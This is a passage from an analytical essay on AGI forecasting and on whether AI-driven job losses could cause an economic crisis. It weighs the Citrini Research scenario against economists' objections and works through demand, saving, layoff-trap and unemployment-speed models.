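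The other estimate came out a year later. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used ten steps to estimate a 0.4% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges had put the probability of such AI by that date at between about 10% and 45%.

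| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| AI does an hour of human work for under $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry produces cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
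| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The step about cost has the lowest probability and the most technical reasoning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain to estimate how much computing an AGI needs, allowing for an error of a factor of 10,000 in either direction. They estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by at most about 100 times within fifteen years. They still gave the step a 16% chance, because software that needs far less computing than a brain could close the gap.

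They expected to be accused of multiplying too many steps, and wrote that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answered that they had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps, and some of their examples show this. They assumed that in a world on the way to AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also that frightened governments would be more likely to regulate and rival countries more likely to start wars. Critics of the multiple-stage fallacy usually say that forecasters forget that success at one step makes the next easier. But success can also provoke resistance, in which case proper conditioning lowers the later probabilities.

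They were less convincing about other routes. AI that learned at human speed would still be useful if developers trained it once, over several years, and then copied it a million times. Doing this before 2043 would leave little time to spare, but it would be possible without the second step. Robots are necessary only because the definition includes nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones. For someone who mainly wants to know when AI could take over office work, as in the Citrini scenario, the fourth step doesn't matter and the bar is much lower.

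Two of the other steps both depend on how much computing an AGI needs. If it needs little, it will be cheap to run, and the world will also need fewer chips to run it. The 46% for chip production therefore has to be an estimate for the case where the cost has already dropped below $25 an hour, which probably makes the chip problem easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they assumed very cheap and efficient chips for this step. A reader who doubts that they went far enough can put in a higher figure, as they invite readers to do. Even raising it to 100% only increases the total from 0.4% to 0.9%.

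Neither forecast has reached its deadline, but AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. Most of that progress was in software, so it has advanced Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's two software steps the most, although people can still dispute whether either is complete. Under the definition they adopted, even language models that read and write as well as people wouldn't count as transformative AGI. Someone who treats both software steps as complete and changes nothing else gets a total probability of 1.7%. Treating the cost step as complete too gives 10%, the lowest figure among the judges.

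Changing nothing else would repeat Silver's mistake, though. If the algorithms arrived much earlier than the forecasters expected, some of their assumptions about AI progress were too pessimistic, and their estimates for the later steps depend on the same assumptions. Early success also leaves more years for building factories and robots. How far to raise the later probabilities is a matter of judgement, but keeping them at their 2023 values is almost certainly wrong.

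### A test for any list of steps

Yudkowsky's advice is to avoid this style of reasoning altogether. That goes too far, because the equation behind it is correct. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

As with the Citrini links, the events don't have to be independent. When the answer is badly wrong, either somebody put in a wrong figure or the outcome didn't need all three events. A small answer isn't suspicious in itself, because a plan that really depends on ten uncertain things usually fails.

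Without multiplication, we would also have to go back to judging stories whole, which people do badly. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments in which people generally gave a combination of events a higher probability than the product of the events' separate probabilities. They concluded that breaking a problem down and calculating gives some protection against such errors. It also lets two people find where they disagree, which they can't do from a general feeling that a story is "too much".

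To judge a late step properly, a forecaster has to imagine that all the earlier ones have happened. If Koehler is right, treating something as true for the sake of argument makes people more confident that it is true. Conditioning carefully on the first six Citrini links could therefore leave a reader too confident in them, a problem neither side of the dispute mentions much. A forecaster can easily take the precaution of writing down figures for the early links before thinking about the late ones.

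When a list of steps ends in a low combined probability, readers should first ask whether each step is necessary. In the Citrini scenario, consumer agents that shop for cheaper insurance aren't necessary for the trouble in prime mortgages, which follows from lost salaries. All eight links belong in an estimate of whether the story will happen as told, but an estimate of whether AI will weaken mortgages should leave out the link about consumer agents, and will be higher as a result.

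The reader should then check whether each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. By the eighth link of the Citrini story, AI has proved able to replace a large share of office staff, employers have been willing to use it that way, and markets have crashed. A reader who thinks Congress is slow in normal times shouldn't simply apply that opinion here. Congress might act faster in such an emergency, which would make late policy less likely than it looks today. It might also have already gone through a year of recession without acting, which would suggest that it is unlikely to act in the next six months.

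The last question is what else could lead to the same outcome, which depends on the outcome the reader cares about. A stock market crash caused by disappointing AI matters to investors, even if white-collar workers who fear for their jobs can ignore it. Suppose an investor gives the Citrini chain a 5% chance, and thinks that if it fails there is still a 10% chance of an equally large fall in share prices for some other reason. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. Completely refuting the Citrini scenario would lower that to 10%, removing less than a third of the investor's risk.

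## Where do economists say the AI crisis argument breaks?

Most of the economists who replied to Citrini Research accepted that AI could ruin particular companies and end some people's careers, but they rejected the claim that an economic crisis would follow. Nearly all of them thought the argument failed at the fifth link, where lost salaries lead to a fall in total spending, but they gave different reasons why total spending would not fall.

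The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) argued that if output rises, somebody must be buying it. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argued in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that falling prices would stop the spiral. He called the essay "a very detailed, very vivid first link in the chain" and said it never reaches the second. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world* that people would spend freely on the remarkable new things AI made possible. Noah Smith complained in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that the essay has no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't see what it assumes.

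The table also includes Krugman and Barro. A speed objection is the claim that a step would take longer than the scenario allows, and a possibility objection is the claim that the step would never happen.

| Critic | What the critic attacks | Speed or possibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities | Collapsing demand alongside rising output: spending must rise somewhere to match the output | Possibility, with a separate speed objection about adoption |
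| Krugman | The fall in total spending: lower prices leave other people with more to spend | Possibility |
| Barro | The premise that only a few people share the gains | Possibility |
| Albrecht | The missing brake, and the jump from a few companies to the whole economy | Mostly possibility |
| Cowen on Marginal Revolution | Weak spending and powerless central banks: new goods attract spending | Possibility |
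| Smith on Noahpinion | The unstated assumptions that connect company failures to a recession | Neither |

Speed was not these critics' main objection. Cowen assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI changes the world faster than he finds plausible, and still answered that there would be no shortage of demand. Smith left open which jobs and companies AI will disrupt. He could think of two "vaguely plausible" ways an AI boom might crash the economy, but considered both unlikely.

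### What the accounting identity rules out

Citadel Securities' argument relies on the same accounting rule that makes the scenario's booming output hard to combine with its shrinking consumption. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, can rise only if consumption, investment, government spending or net exports rise too. Economists call this rule an identity because it is true by definition.

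Albrecht uses the same identity against "Ghost GDP", Citrini Research's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owner receives the revenue and either spends or saves it.

This is a sound objection to a scenario in which output booms while every kind of spending shrinks, but not to one in which output shrinks too. If a factory builds 100 cars and sells 80, the 20 unsold cars count as investment, so output and spending both equal 100 cars. When the manufacturer then cuts production to 80, output and spending both equal 80, so the identity still holds even though production has fallen by a fifth.

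Citrini Research could therefore meet the objection by giving up its claim that the output "is still there". Citadel Securities concedes this when it says that a lasting contraction would require labour income to fall without a compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. Whether the compensation would be large enough depends on the amounts involved rather than on definitions.

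In the Citrini scenario, ten percentage points of national income move from workers to the owners of capital. If workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, the shift cuts consumer spending by 7% of national income, before anyone reacts to the lost sales. Albrecht points out that technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which he calls the opposite of a demand collapse. Citadel Securities puts AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. AI investment would have to rise to about 9% of GDP to make up for the lost consumer spending on its own.

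Cowen reaches a similar conclusion to Citadel Securities through Say's Law, the principle that producing goods generates the income needed to buy them. He asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if most people couldn't afford what AI produces. This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI companies grow rich without customers. But firms that expect few customers may not produce the goods, and then neither the output nor the income exists. Say's Law holds only if people spend what they earn or lend it to someone who will.

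### Lower prices and other people's spending

Barro imagines a married couple who are both nurses and keep their jobs. Even at 10.2% unemployment, almost nine in ten workers would still have jobs. The couple pay less for insurance and holidays, and save 2–3% on a house because they no longer need a buyer's agent. They may spend the savings on renovating their home, or on sending their children to summer camp for six weeks instead of three. Those purchases create jobs for builders and camp staff that nobody would think of as AI jobs.

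Barro also finds a contradiction in the scenario. The falling labour share implies that the gains go mostly to the owners of AI companies. Yet firms cancel software contracts because the AI alternative is cheaper, so they gain too. If DoorDash's margins disappear, the money stays with diners, drivers or restaurants.

Customers do gain, but many of the customers in Citrini Research's memo are other companies, and a company can keep its savings as profit. Suppose a software firm's employees lose $100 of income and would have spent $90 of it. If the firm's former clients lower their prices and the $100 ends up with nurses who also spend 90% of it, consumer spending is unchanged. If the clients keep the money and their shareholders spend 20% of it, consumer spending falls by $70. Krugman and Barro assume something close to the first case, while Citrini assumes something close to the second.

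Who gains also depends on the price of AI. The company in Citrini's third link cuts its staff costs by $30 million and spends an extra $15 million on AI. If AI companies compete with one another, that $15 million bill will fall. At the 30% annual decline in AI costs assumed in one recent model, the same AI would cost about $11 million after a year and $3 million after five. AI companies would receive less of the gain, and the savings would go to the businesses that use AI and their customers. This strengthens Barro's argument that the gains wouldn't go only to AI companies, though it doesn't determine how much reaches households.

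Albrecht's natural brake is the price system as a whole. When something becomes cheap, people buy more of it, and the workers who used to provide it move to tasks where they are still worth paying. He illustrates this move with comparative advantage, the principle that people should do what they give up least to do. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and ten times better at personal care. In the time AI takes to do one person's hour of care, it could do the coding that takes a person ten hours. A person who provides that care gives up only one hour of coding, so people have the comparative advantage in care even though AI is better at both jobs.

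Comparative advantage means there is useful work for people to do, but it doesn't set their pay. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall and calls this the adjustment that keeps people competitive. But total spending can fall as much when a million people have their pay halved as when half a million lose all of theirs.

The model with the 30% decline in AI costs comes from *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a preprint by a researcher in electrical engineering. Chen names three conditions under which lower prices would fail to make up for lost wages. Companies would have to keep much of the saving as profit. Households would have to spend heavily on things that AI doesn't make much cheaper, such as housing, healthcare and education. And many people would have to owe fixed payments on debts such as mortgages, which don't shrink when prices fall.

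Debt is also Krugman's one exception. Chen roughly estimates its effect on a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the required debt payments. Under Chen's assumptions about how much incomes vary, the borrower's annual risk of default is about 2%. It rises to 18% if income falls permanently by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. Chen calculated these figures with a formula rather than from mortgage records. Chen adds that a wider crisis also requires that many borrowers lose income at the same time and that lenders can't or won't change the terms of their loans.

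### A model in which output halves

About a month before the Citrini essay, the economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth*, asked what it would take for AI to shrink an economy. He starts with an island of 100 workers and ten owners, who live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn, while each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off, because fish are cheap. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

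His model turns this story into an equation:

Output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is what households buy regardless of their income. The average propensity to consume is the average of workers' and owners' marginal propensities to consume, weighted by each group's share of income. Firms produce only what they can sell, and at this stage Imas assumes nobody invests.

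He gives workers a propensity to consume of 0.9 and owners one of 0.2. If workers receive 60% of income, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

AI then reduces the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. The average propensity falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. If firms kept producing 100, households would buy 40 + 23.5 = 63.5, so firms cut production. That lowers incomes, and households cut back again. Output settles at 40/0.765, or about 52.

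The slump is enormous, but output eventually stops falling because *r*, the average propensity to consume in the earlier formula for successive rounds of losses, 1/(1 − *r*), stays well below 1. So an economy can lose half its output even when something stops the spiral. Citrini Research didn't need to claim that there was "no natural brake", and critics who find one haven't yet shown that the slump would be small.

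Imas also calculates how far the labour share can fall before output does. If workers receive a share *s* of income, the average propensity is 0.2 + 0.7*s*. Let *g* be the factor by which baseline consumption grows, so that *g* = 1.5 means growth of 50%. Output is then 38*g*/(0.8 − 0.7*s*), and it stays at 100 or above as long as

*s* ≥ (0.8 − 0.38*g*)/0.7.

If baseline consumption doesn't grow, this threshold is 0.60, and any fall in the labour share reduces output. If baseline consumption grows by half, the labour share can fall to 0.33 before output falls. If it grows by a factor of more than about 2.1, no fall in the labour share can reduce output.

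The result therefore depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices drop. In Imas's example, a 30% fall in prices raises baseline consumption by only about 5%, which puts the threshold at 0.57. If households instead kept spending the same dollar amount on these purchases, they would buy about 43% more, and the threshold would be 0.37. Even then, a labour share of 0.05 would reduce output to 71.

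Imas defends the idea that people run out of wants with an example from Luis Garicano. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't use 40,000 times as much of it. The example is convincing for light but not for consumption as a whole, because people spent the money they saved on other things. Cowen's argument about new goods amounts to a claim that *g* will be high.

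### Investment and the floor on interest rates

Imas's simple model treats saved money as if it vanished. But savers put their money in banks, shares or bonds, and firms use some of it to build things. If owners save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates should fall until more projects become worth financing, and investment then replaces the missing consumption.

This works only if interest rates can fall far enough. People can hold cash, which pays no interest, so they won't accept much less than zero on their savings. Economists call it a liquidity trap when saving still exceeds investment at the lowest possible rate. Output then falls until people are too poor to save more than firms invest.

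Imas adds investment to his example, starting at 15% of output. After AI reduces the labour share to 5%, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep the economy at its old size. He thinks that is unrealistic without many more profitable projects, and calculates that output would fall to about 37. This figure follows if baseline consumption is 23 and firms continue to invest 15% of output, since 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37. The slump is deeper than in the simple model because firms with fewer customers invest less.

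Cowen denies that an economy full of new technology would fall into a liquidity trap. He says that a trap needs a "pretty miserable environment" for investment and consumption, whereas rapid progress in AI would offer many attractive things to finance and buy. He also expects falling prices to encourage spending by making people's savings worth more. But falling prices also make debts harder to repay.

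Cowen has the better argument as long as companies are competing to build data centres, power plants and robots, because a scramble for capital is hard to reconcile with a shortage of things to invest in. His argument is weaker later, when the machines exist and their owners are looking for customers. Imas's model compares an economy before and after AI, and doesn't cover the construction boom in between.

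Governments can also counter the crisis by giving people money directly. Imas argues that lower interest rates wouldn't help much, because workers have no income and owners have few unmet wants. If factories are standing idle, the extra spending from direct payments is less likely to cause inflation than in an economy already producing all it can. The obstacle to these payments is political, as it is in Citrini's eighth link.

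Imas thinks that AI will probably not shrink the economy, for four reasons: the labour share would have to fall very far, people keep finding new things to want, those new wants create new places to invest, and governments would probably act before output fell. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because with his own estimate of 5% growth in baseline consumption, output starts to fall once the labour share drops from 60% to below 57%. Citadel Securities similarly claims that a lasting slump requires near-total replacement of human labour. In this model, that is true only if people respond strongly to lower prices or firms invest much more, so the argument depends mostly on new wants and new investment.

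### When people save too little

Imas also describes *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation can shrink an economy through too little saving rather than too few customers.

People in this model work when young and live on their savings when old. Those savings pay for the economy's buildings and machines. Some workers write software, and others provide services that no machine can perform. Then better technology makes software last longer. At first programmers earn more, because their work stays useful for years. But as old software accumulates, firms need fewer people to write new software, and programmers move into services, where they push down wages. Young people earn less and so save less, and the next generation has fewer machines to work with.

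In one simulation where people save a relatively small part of their income, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages fall by 25%, and the stock of physical capital falls by 65%. With a much higher assumed saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

High saving causes the slump in Imas's demand model but prevents it in *Robots Are Us*, which complicates the reply that the owners of AI will save their profits and so finance investment. Giving money to people who will spend it immediately would help in the first model but could make things worse in the second. Imas prefers to give everyone a stake in a national investment fund, like the one that pays dividends to residents of Alaska, because it would support both spending and saving.

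*Robots Are Us* offers little support for a crisis in 2028. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have decades to notice that the economy was running short of capital.

### Would firms see the danger and stop?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model of why self-interest might not stop firms from laying off workers, even if layoffs destroy the demand that firms depend on and every firm understands this.

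One set of their illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, shows how their argument works. Seven identical firms share an industry's sales equally. AI can do a task for $30, saving the firm $70. The worker who used to do it recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so loses $70. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. The firm that automates the task loses only a seventh of this, or $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

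The cost of automating a task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest tasks to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, which is the $70 it saves minus the $5 it loses in sales. It therefore automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the whole $35 they lose in sales between them and stop at 35%. Automation would then raise each firm's profit by about $6 for every $100 it originally paid in wages. When the firms act separately, the gain is less than $2, because each firm's automation reduces the others' sales.

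Knowing this doesn't help any firm, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whether or not it automates, so it does better by automating too. More competition makes the problem worse, because a firm with a smaller share of the market bears less of the damage it causes. A monopolist would bear all of it and stop automating at 35%.

The size of the problem depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they quickly find work at their old pay, the industry loses no sales and firms automate the right amount. If they move to better jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses, but they accept that if people find new work quickly enough, the effect may be too small to detect.

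They also answer Albrecht's point about wages. Lower wages do discourage firms from replacing people with AI. But if wages have to fall almost to the cost of AI before firms stop, workers' purchasing power collapses because of low pay instead of unemployment.

Their model supports the claim that firms won't act as a brake, but it doesn't produce Citrini's crisis. In the main version, firms make the same quantity of goods after automating as before, and prices fall until customers buy everything. Weaker spending therefore lowers revenue and profits but not physical output. Albrecht would expect prices to behave in much the same way.

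The two researchers judge policies by whether they stop firms from automating too much. In this example, a tax of $30 on each automated task would stop them, because it charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not, because a firm would receive its share of the extra spending whether or not it automated. But a basic income could achieve a different aim, preventing a slump, because it adds to total spending.

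Chen models the spiral over time. In the model, firms replace workers, spending falls, and firms respond to shrinking profits by automating more, while new kinds of work draw people back into employment. Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the median simulation, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of simulations, demand fell short by more than 30%.

That 14% depends on the range of assumptions Chen chose to try, so it is not the probability of a crisis. Some of those assumptions are deliberately severe. For example, the main calibration assumes owners of capital spend 15 cents of an extra dollar, although Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents.

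The mathematics also has problems. In the proof as printed, a stronger displacement effect makes the economy more stable, which is the reverse of the stated conclusion. With Chen's own values, the formula gives a runaway spiral only if AI capability grows by at least 44% a year, yet the paper uses 40% as an example of a runaway spiral. The paper is more believable when it finds that the outcome depends mainly on how fast AI improves and how fast new work appears.

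### From disputed steps to disputed quantities

Each link in the Citrini scenario is plausible if other things stay equal. A manager who loses her salary spends less, given current prices, interest rates and taxes. But when AI replaces managers across the economy, those conditions change. Services become cheaper, savers look for somewhere to put their money, and voters demand help. Someone who checks the links one at a time, imagining a single manager or firm, leaves out the changes that the earlier links would cause.

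The offsetting forces the critics cite are open to the same complaint. Lower prices help nurses if employers don't cut their pay when displaced office workers retrain for nursing, and profits finance investment if firms expect customers. Albrecht is right that a story about a few companies can't establish what happens to a whole economy, but we also can't tell how large the effect will be from a general principle about prices.

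Imas's equation at least lets the two sides disagree about numbers. Suppose the labour share falls from 56% to 46%, as in the Citrini scenario, and his propensities of 0.9 and 0.2 are right. If nothing else changes, consumer spending falls by 7% of output at first, and by about 15% once the people who lost sales have cut back too. With propensities of 0.85 and 0.35, nearer to the estimates Chen cites, the final loss is about 12%, which would still be a severe slump.

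In the 15% case, several things could close the gap. Households could increase their baseline consumption by 17% in response to lower prices, roughly as Krugman and Barro expect. Firms could invest an extra 7% of output, as Citadel Securities' argument requires. Or the government could tax owners and pass 10% of national income to workers (around $3 trillion a year in the United States). A combination of these would need less of each.

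There is some historical reason to expect such offsets. According to Chen, the American labour share has fallen by about 19% from its 1960 peak, and the economy has grown many times larger since then. New purchases, investment and government spending more than made up for the shift away from wages. In the Citrini scenario, the labour share falls from 56% to 46%, a similar proportional drop of 18%, but over four years instead of six decades.

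## What does "it would not happen that fast" deny?

People who respond to the Citrini scenario by saying "it would not happen that fast" can mean three different things.

Someone who says "it would not happen that fast" may mean that the crisis will come later. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni holds roughly this view. He calls the spiral of layoffs and falling demand overstated and expects it to take longer than many people think, because institutional obstacles slow the use of AI and democratic governments will eventually adjust their policies. He says these "buy time", but he still expects major economic upheaval. Someone who agrees with him has rejected the date of June 2028 and little else. The date matters a great deal to an investor betting on a crash by then, or to an accountant who retires in 2031, but a later date is no reason to think the argument is wrong.

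Someone who says "it would not happen that fast" may instead mean that the damage will be milder because people will have time to adjust. Citadel Securities argues that the risk of displacement falls as adoption slows. This can become a possibility objection. Suppose lenders can survive 3% of their borrowers defaulting in a year but not 10%. If slower layoffs keep defaults at 3% a year, the lenders never fail, even though just as many people eventually lose their jobs.

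Or they may be politely saying that the crisis will never come. Only this meaning is a possibility objection from the start. It needs a reason that time doesn't weaken, such as customers who will always insist on a human doctor.

Critics often combine these claims. Citadel Securities lists five conditions for a lasting slump: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment, and unlimited growth in computing power. The first and last are mainly about speed. The other three are about whether a slump would follow at all, so someone could accept them and still expect AI to spread very quickly.

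### When a slower pace prevents the damage

Suppose AI eliminates 200 jobs in a labour force of 1,000, and the people who lose them take a year, on average, to find new work. If the losses are spread over ten years, 20 people lose their jobs each year, and only about 20 are out of work at any time, because people find jobs about as fast as others lose them. If the losses are spread over two years, 100 people lose their jobs each year, and the number out of work climbs to 86.

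The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *D* be the share of the labour force that AI displaces, spread evenly over *T* years. The reabsorption rate, *f*, is the rate per year at which displaced workers find new work, so the average search lasts 1/*f* years. Each year, unemployment rises by *D*/*T* as people lose jobs and falls by *f* times the number already out of work. Extra unemployment therefore peaks at the end of the *T* years, at

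peak = *D*/(*fT*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*)).

The table shows this peak, in percentage points, when AI displaces 20% of the labour force.

| Average time to find new work | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (*f* = 1) | 8.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 years (*f* = 0.5) | 12.6 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 years (*f* = 0.1) | 18.1 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| Never (*f* = 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

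If people who lose their jobs find work within a year or so, the speed objection is decisive, because spreading the losses over ten years turns a catastrophe into something like a mild recession. If they never find work, spreading out the losses only postpones the result. Between these cases, a slower pace helps less than people might expect. When the average search takes ten years, spreading the losses over ten years instead of two still leaves a peak of 12.6 points.

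For a given *D*, the peak depends only on *f* multiplied by *T*. Making the layoffs ten times slower has the same effect on the peak as helping people find work ten times faster. So judging whether a transition is slow enough requires an estimate of how quickly displaced workers find jobs.

The scenario ends with unemployment at 10.2%, which can serve as a rough threshold. That is about six points above the 4.28% that Citadel Securities reported in February 2026. If AI displaces 20% of workers and the average job search lasts one year, the layoffs have to take more than about three and a quarter years to keep peak unemployment below 10.2%. They have to take more than about six and a half years if the average search lasts two years, and more than about thirty-two if it lasts ten.

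A slower pace lowers peak unemployment, but in this model it doesn't reduce the total time people spend out of work. In the example of 200 lost jobs, the workers lose 200 years of employment between them whether the layoffs take two years or ten. Lenders and shops benefit from the lower peak because fewer of their customers are out of work at once. A worker who loses her job in year seven is no better off than if she had lost it in year one, unless she finds another more easily because fewer people are looking.

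### Will AI take the new jobs too?

Citrini Research comes close to claiming that *f* is zero. It argues that when technology destroyed jobs in the past, people moved into new ones that needed a human, but that AI "improves at the very tasks humans would redeploy to." A programmer can't move into managing AI systems if AI manages them better, and self-driving vehicles later threaten the driving jobs that the first wave of displaced workers moved into.

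Some details of the scenario point to a higher *f*. Openings in construction, healthcare and the trades stay fairly stable while office jobs disappear. The product manager who becomes an Uber driver finds that work after six months. If everyone found work that quickly, *f* would be 2, and displacing 20% of the labour force over two years would add only 4.9 percentage points to unemployment.

But she earns $45,000 instead of $180,000. For the argument about spending, the relevant *f* is the rate at which people find work at something like their old pay, and for her that rate may be zero. If 20% of workers earn average pay and permanently lose three quarters of it, total wages fall by 15%, however slowly it happens. The unemployment rate would hardly reflect this loss. Citrini Research makes the same qualification when it says that many people won't find new work "at anything like their prior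 wage."

Critics who rely on slow diffusion therefore need to show that well-paid work will be available, not just any work. Albrecht's point about comparative advantage supports a high *f* for employment but not for pay.

Citrini Research also writes that "the real villain is time", meaning that AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. This is in tension with the claim that AI takes the new jobs as well. If it does, ten extra years won't bring displaced workers back into good jobs. The extra time would help only if governments used it to arrange another source of income for those workers, or if lenders and households used it to reduce their debts. If time is the main problem, slower adoption would remove much of the danger, as Citadel Securities believes.

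### What the simple model leaves out

The most important omission is the effect of unemployment on spending. People without jobs buy less, so other people lose their jobs. Suppose each unemployed person causes *b* further job losses a year. Unemployment then shrinks at a rate of *f* − *b* instead of *f*. If *f* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the net rate is 0.5, so the peak is 12.6 points over two years and 4.0 over ten, the same as when the average search takes two years.

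An unemployed person who searches for 1/*f* years causes *b*/*f* further job losses in that time, which is the *r* from the earlier calculation of how much a first round of job losses grows. If *r* reaches 1, as "no natural brake" implies, people lose jobs at least as fast as others find them, and slowing AI down no longer keeps the peak low. So the speed objection can fail even if AI leaves people plenty of new jobs.

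Lower prices work in the opposite direction. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. AI added 7.2 points to unemployment when cheaper products barely increased sales, and almost nothing when they increased sales a lot. In the main version, human employment dropped sharply when AI arrived, recovered about half of the loss and then stayed below its level without AI. The simple model can't produce that result, because with any *f* above zero it eventually returns everyone to work.

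The simulation also suggests that a slower transition would hurt different people. When AI cost nearly as much as a human worker, firms stopped dismissing people, and AI displaced workers only by filling vacancies that people would otherwise have filled. A firm that needs to shrink its staff by 2% a year can often do so by not replacing people who leave. This hurts graduates looking for a first job, few of whom have a large mortgage, while the prime borrowers in Citrini's seventh link would mostly keep their salaries. Chen points out that hiring freezes are the hardest kind of displacement to detect, because the affected jobs never appear.

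Another simplification is that *f* stays constant. People probably find work faster when fewer others are looking, which makes a slow transition even safer. But a slow transition also gives AI longer to learn the new jobs. Suppose AI displaces 20% of workers over ten years, and the average job search takes one year during the first five years but ten years from then on. Unemployment then peaks at 9.1 points, slightly higher than if the same number of people had lost their jobs over two years and the average search had still taken one year.

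The job losses may not be spread evenly either. Citadel Securities argues that technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. An S-curve can take ten years and still have a very fast middle. If three quarters of the job losses came in the middle two years, the peak would be 6.6 points instead of 2.0, even with one-year searches.

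*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a sudden jump in unemployment. In its model, firms can use people, machines or both. As AI improves, unemployment may first rise gradually. But once the economy has split into firms with only human workers and firms with only machines, a small further improvement can wipe out all the human-only firms at once. A gradual rise in unemployment therefore doesn't guarantee that later increases will also be gradual.

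Chen's model includes both the effect on spending and the S-curve. Chen notes that if firms adopt AI slowly, institutions have time to absorb the displacement. The simulated crises come from cases where adoption is rapid and new work is scarce. But Chen's main settings take adoption from 10% to 90% of its eventual level in about 2.2 years. At a quarter of that speed, it would take almost nine years. The main simulations therefore assume that firms adopt AI very fast, which is what people who make the speed objection doubt.

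### How the dates slip

A story can miss its deadline even when none of its steps is wrong. Suppose it has six steps that happen one after another, and each has an even chance of finishing within four months of the one before. The chance that the whole story finishes within 24 months can be only 24%, even though six periods of four months add up to 24 months.

The reason is that a step can run very late but can't take less than zero time. The calculation assumes that each step takes an independent, exponentially distributed time, so its chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has already taken. Such a step has a median time of four months but an average of almost six, because it occasionally takes a year or more. With six steps in a row, one long delay is quite likely, and the others are rarely short enough to make up for it. The story doesn't reach a 50% chance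 of finishing until about 33 months, and the chance rises to 84% by 48 months.

This makes "it would not happen that fast" a safe prediction about almost any story with many dated steps, including stories that later come true. It also means a missed deadline proves little. Suppose a reader thinks the six-step story is equally likely to happen on this timetable or never. If it hasn't finished after 24 months, the reader should still give it a 43% chance of eventually happening, and after 48 months, a 14% chance.

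The Citrini steps partly overlap, so their delays add up less. Consumer agents and staff cuts, for example, can spread at the same time. But a single obstacle can slow several steps at once. If AI agents make too many mistakes to be trusted, companies will delay both staff cuts and software cancellations.

Moving all the dates back by the same amount also assumes that the later steps would work equally well in a later year, which is doubtful for the financial steps. Citrini Research stresses that the mortgages in its scenario are sound when the banks make them and that the world changes afterwards, so the damage depends on surprise. If AI replaces office workers over fifteen years, banks will see their customers' incomes falling and ask for larger deposits. Investors who commit money to private credit for seven to ten years will get much of it back and can decide whether to lend to software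 companies again. Lenders sometimes ignore obvious dangers, but someone who predicts the same financial crisis ten years later has to explain why lenders would ignore them for that long.

### What a fast pace would imply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the Citrini scenario absurdly fast but doesn't think this settles the matter. He invites readers to push the dates back and judge the economics separately. He expects large gains in living standards instead of a slump, and thinks the government could deal with any shortage of spending by giving people money.

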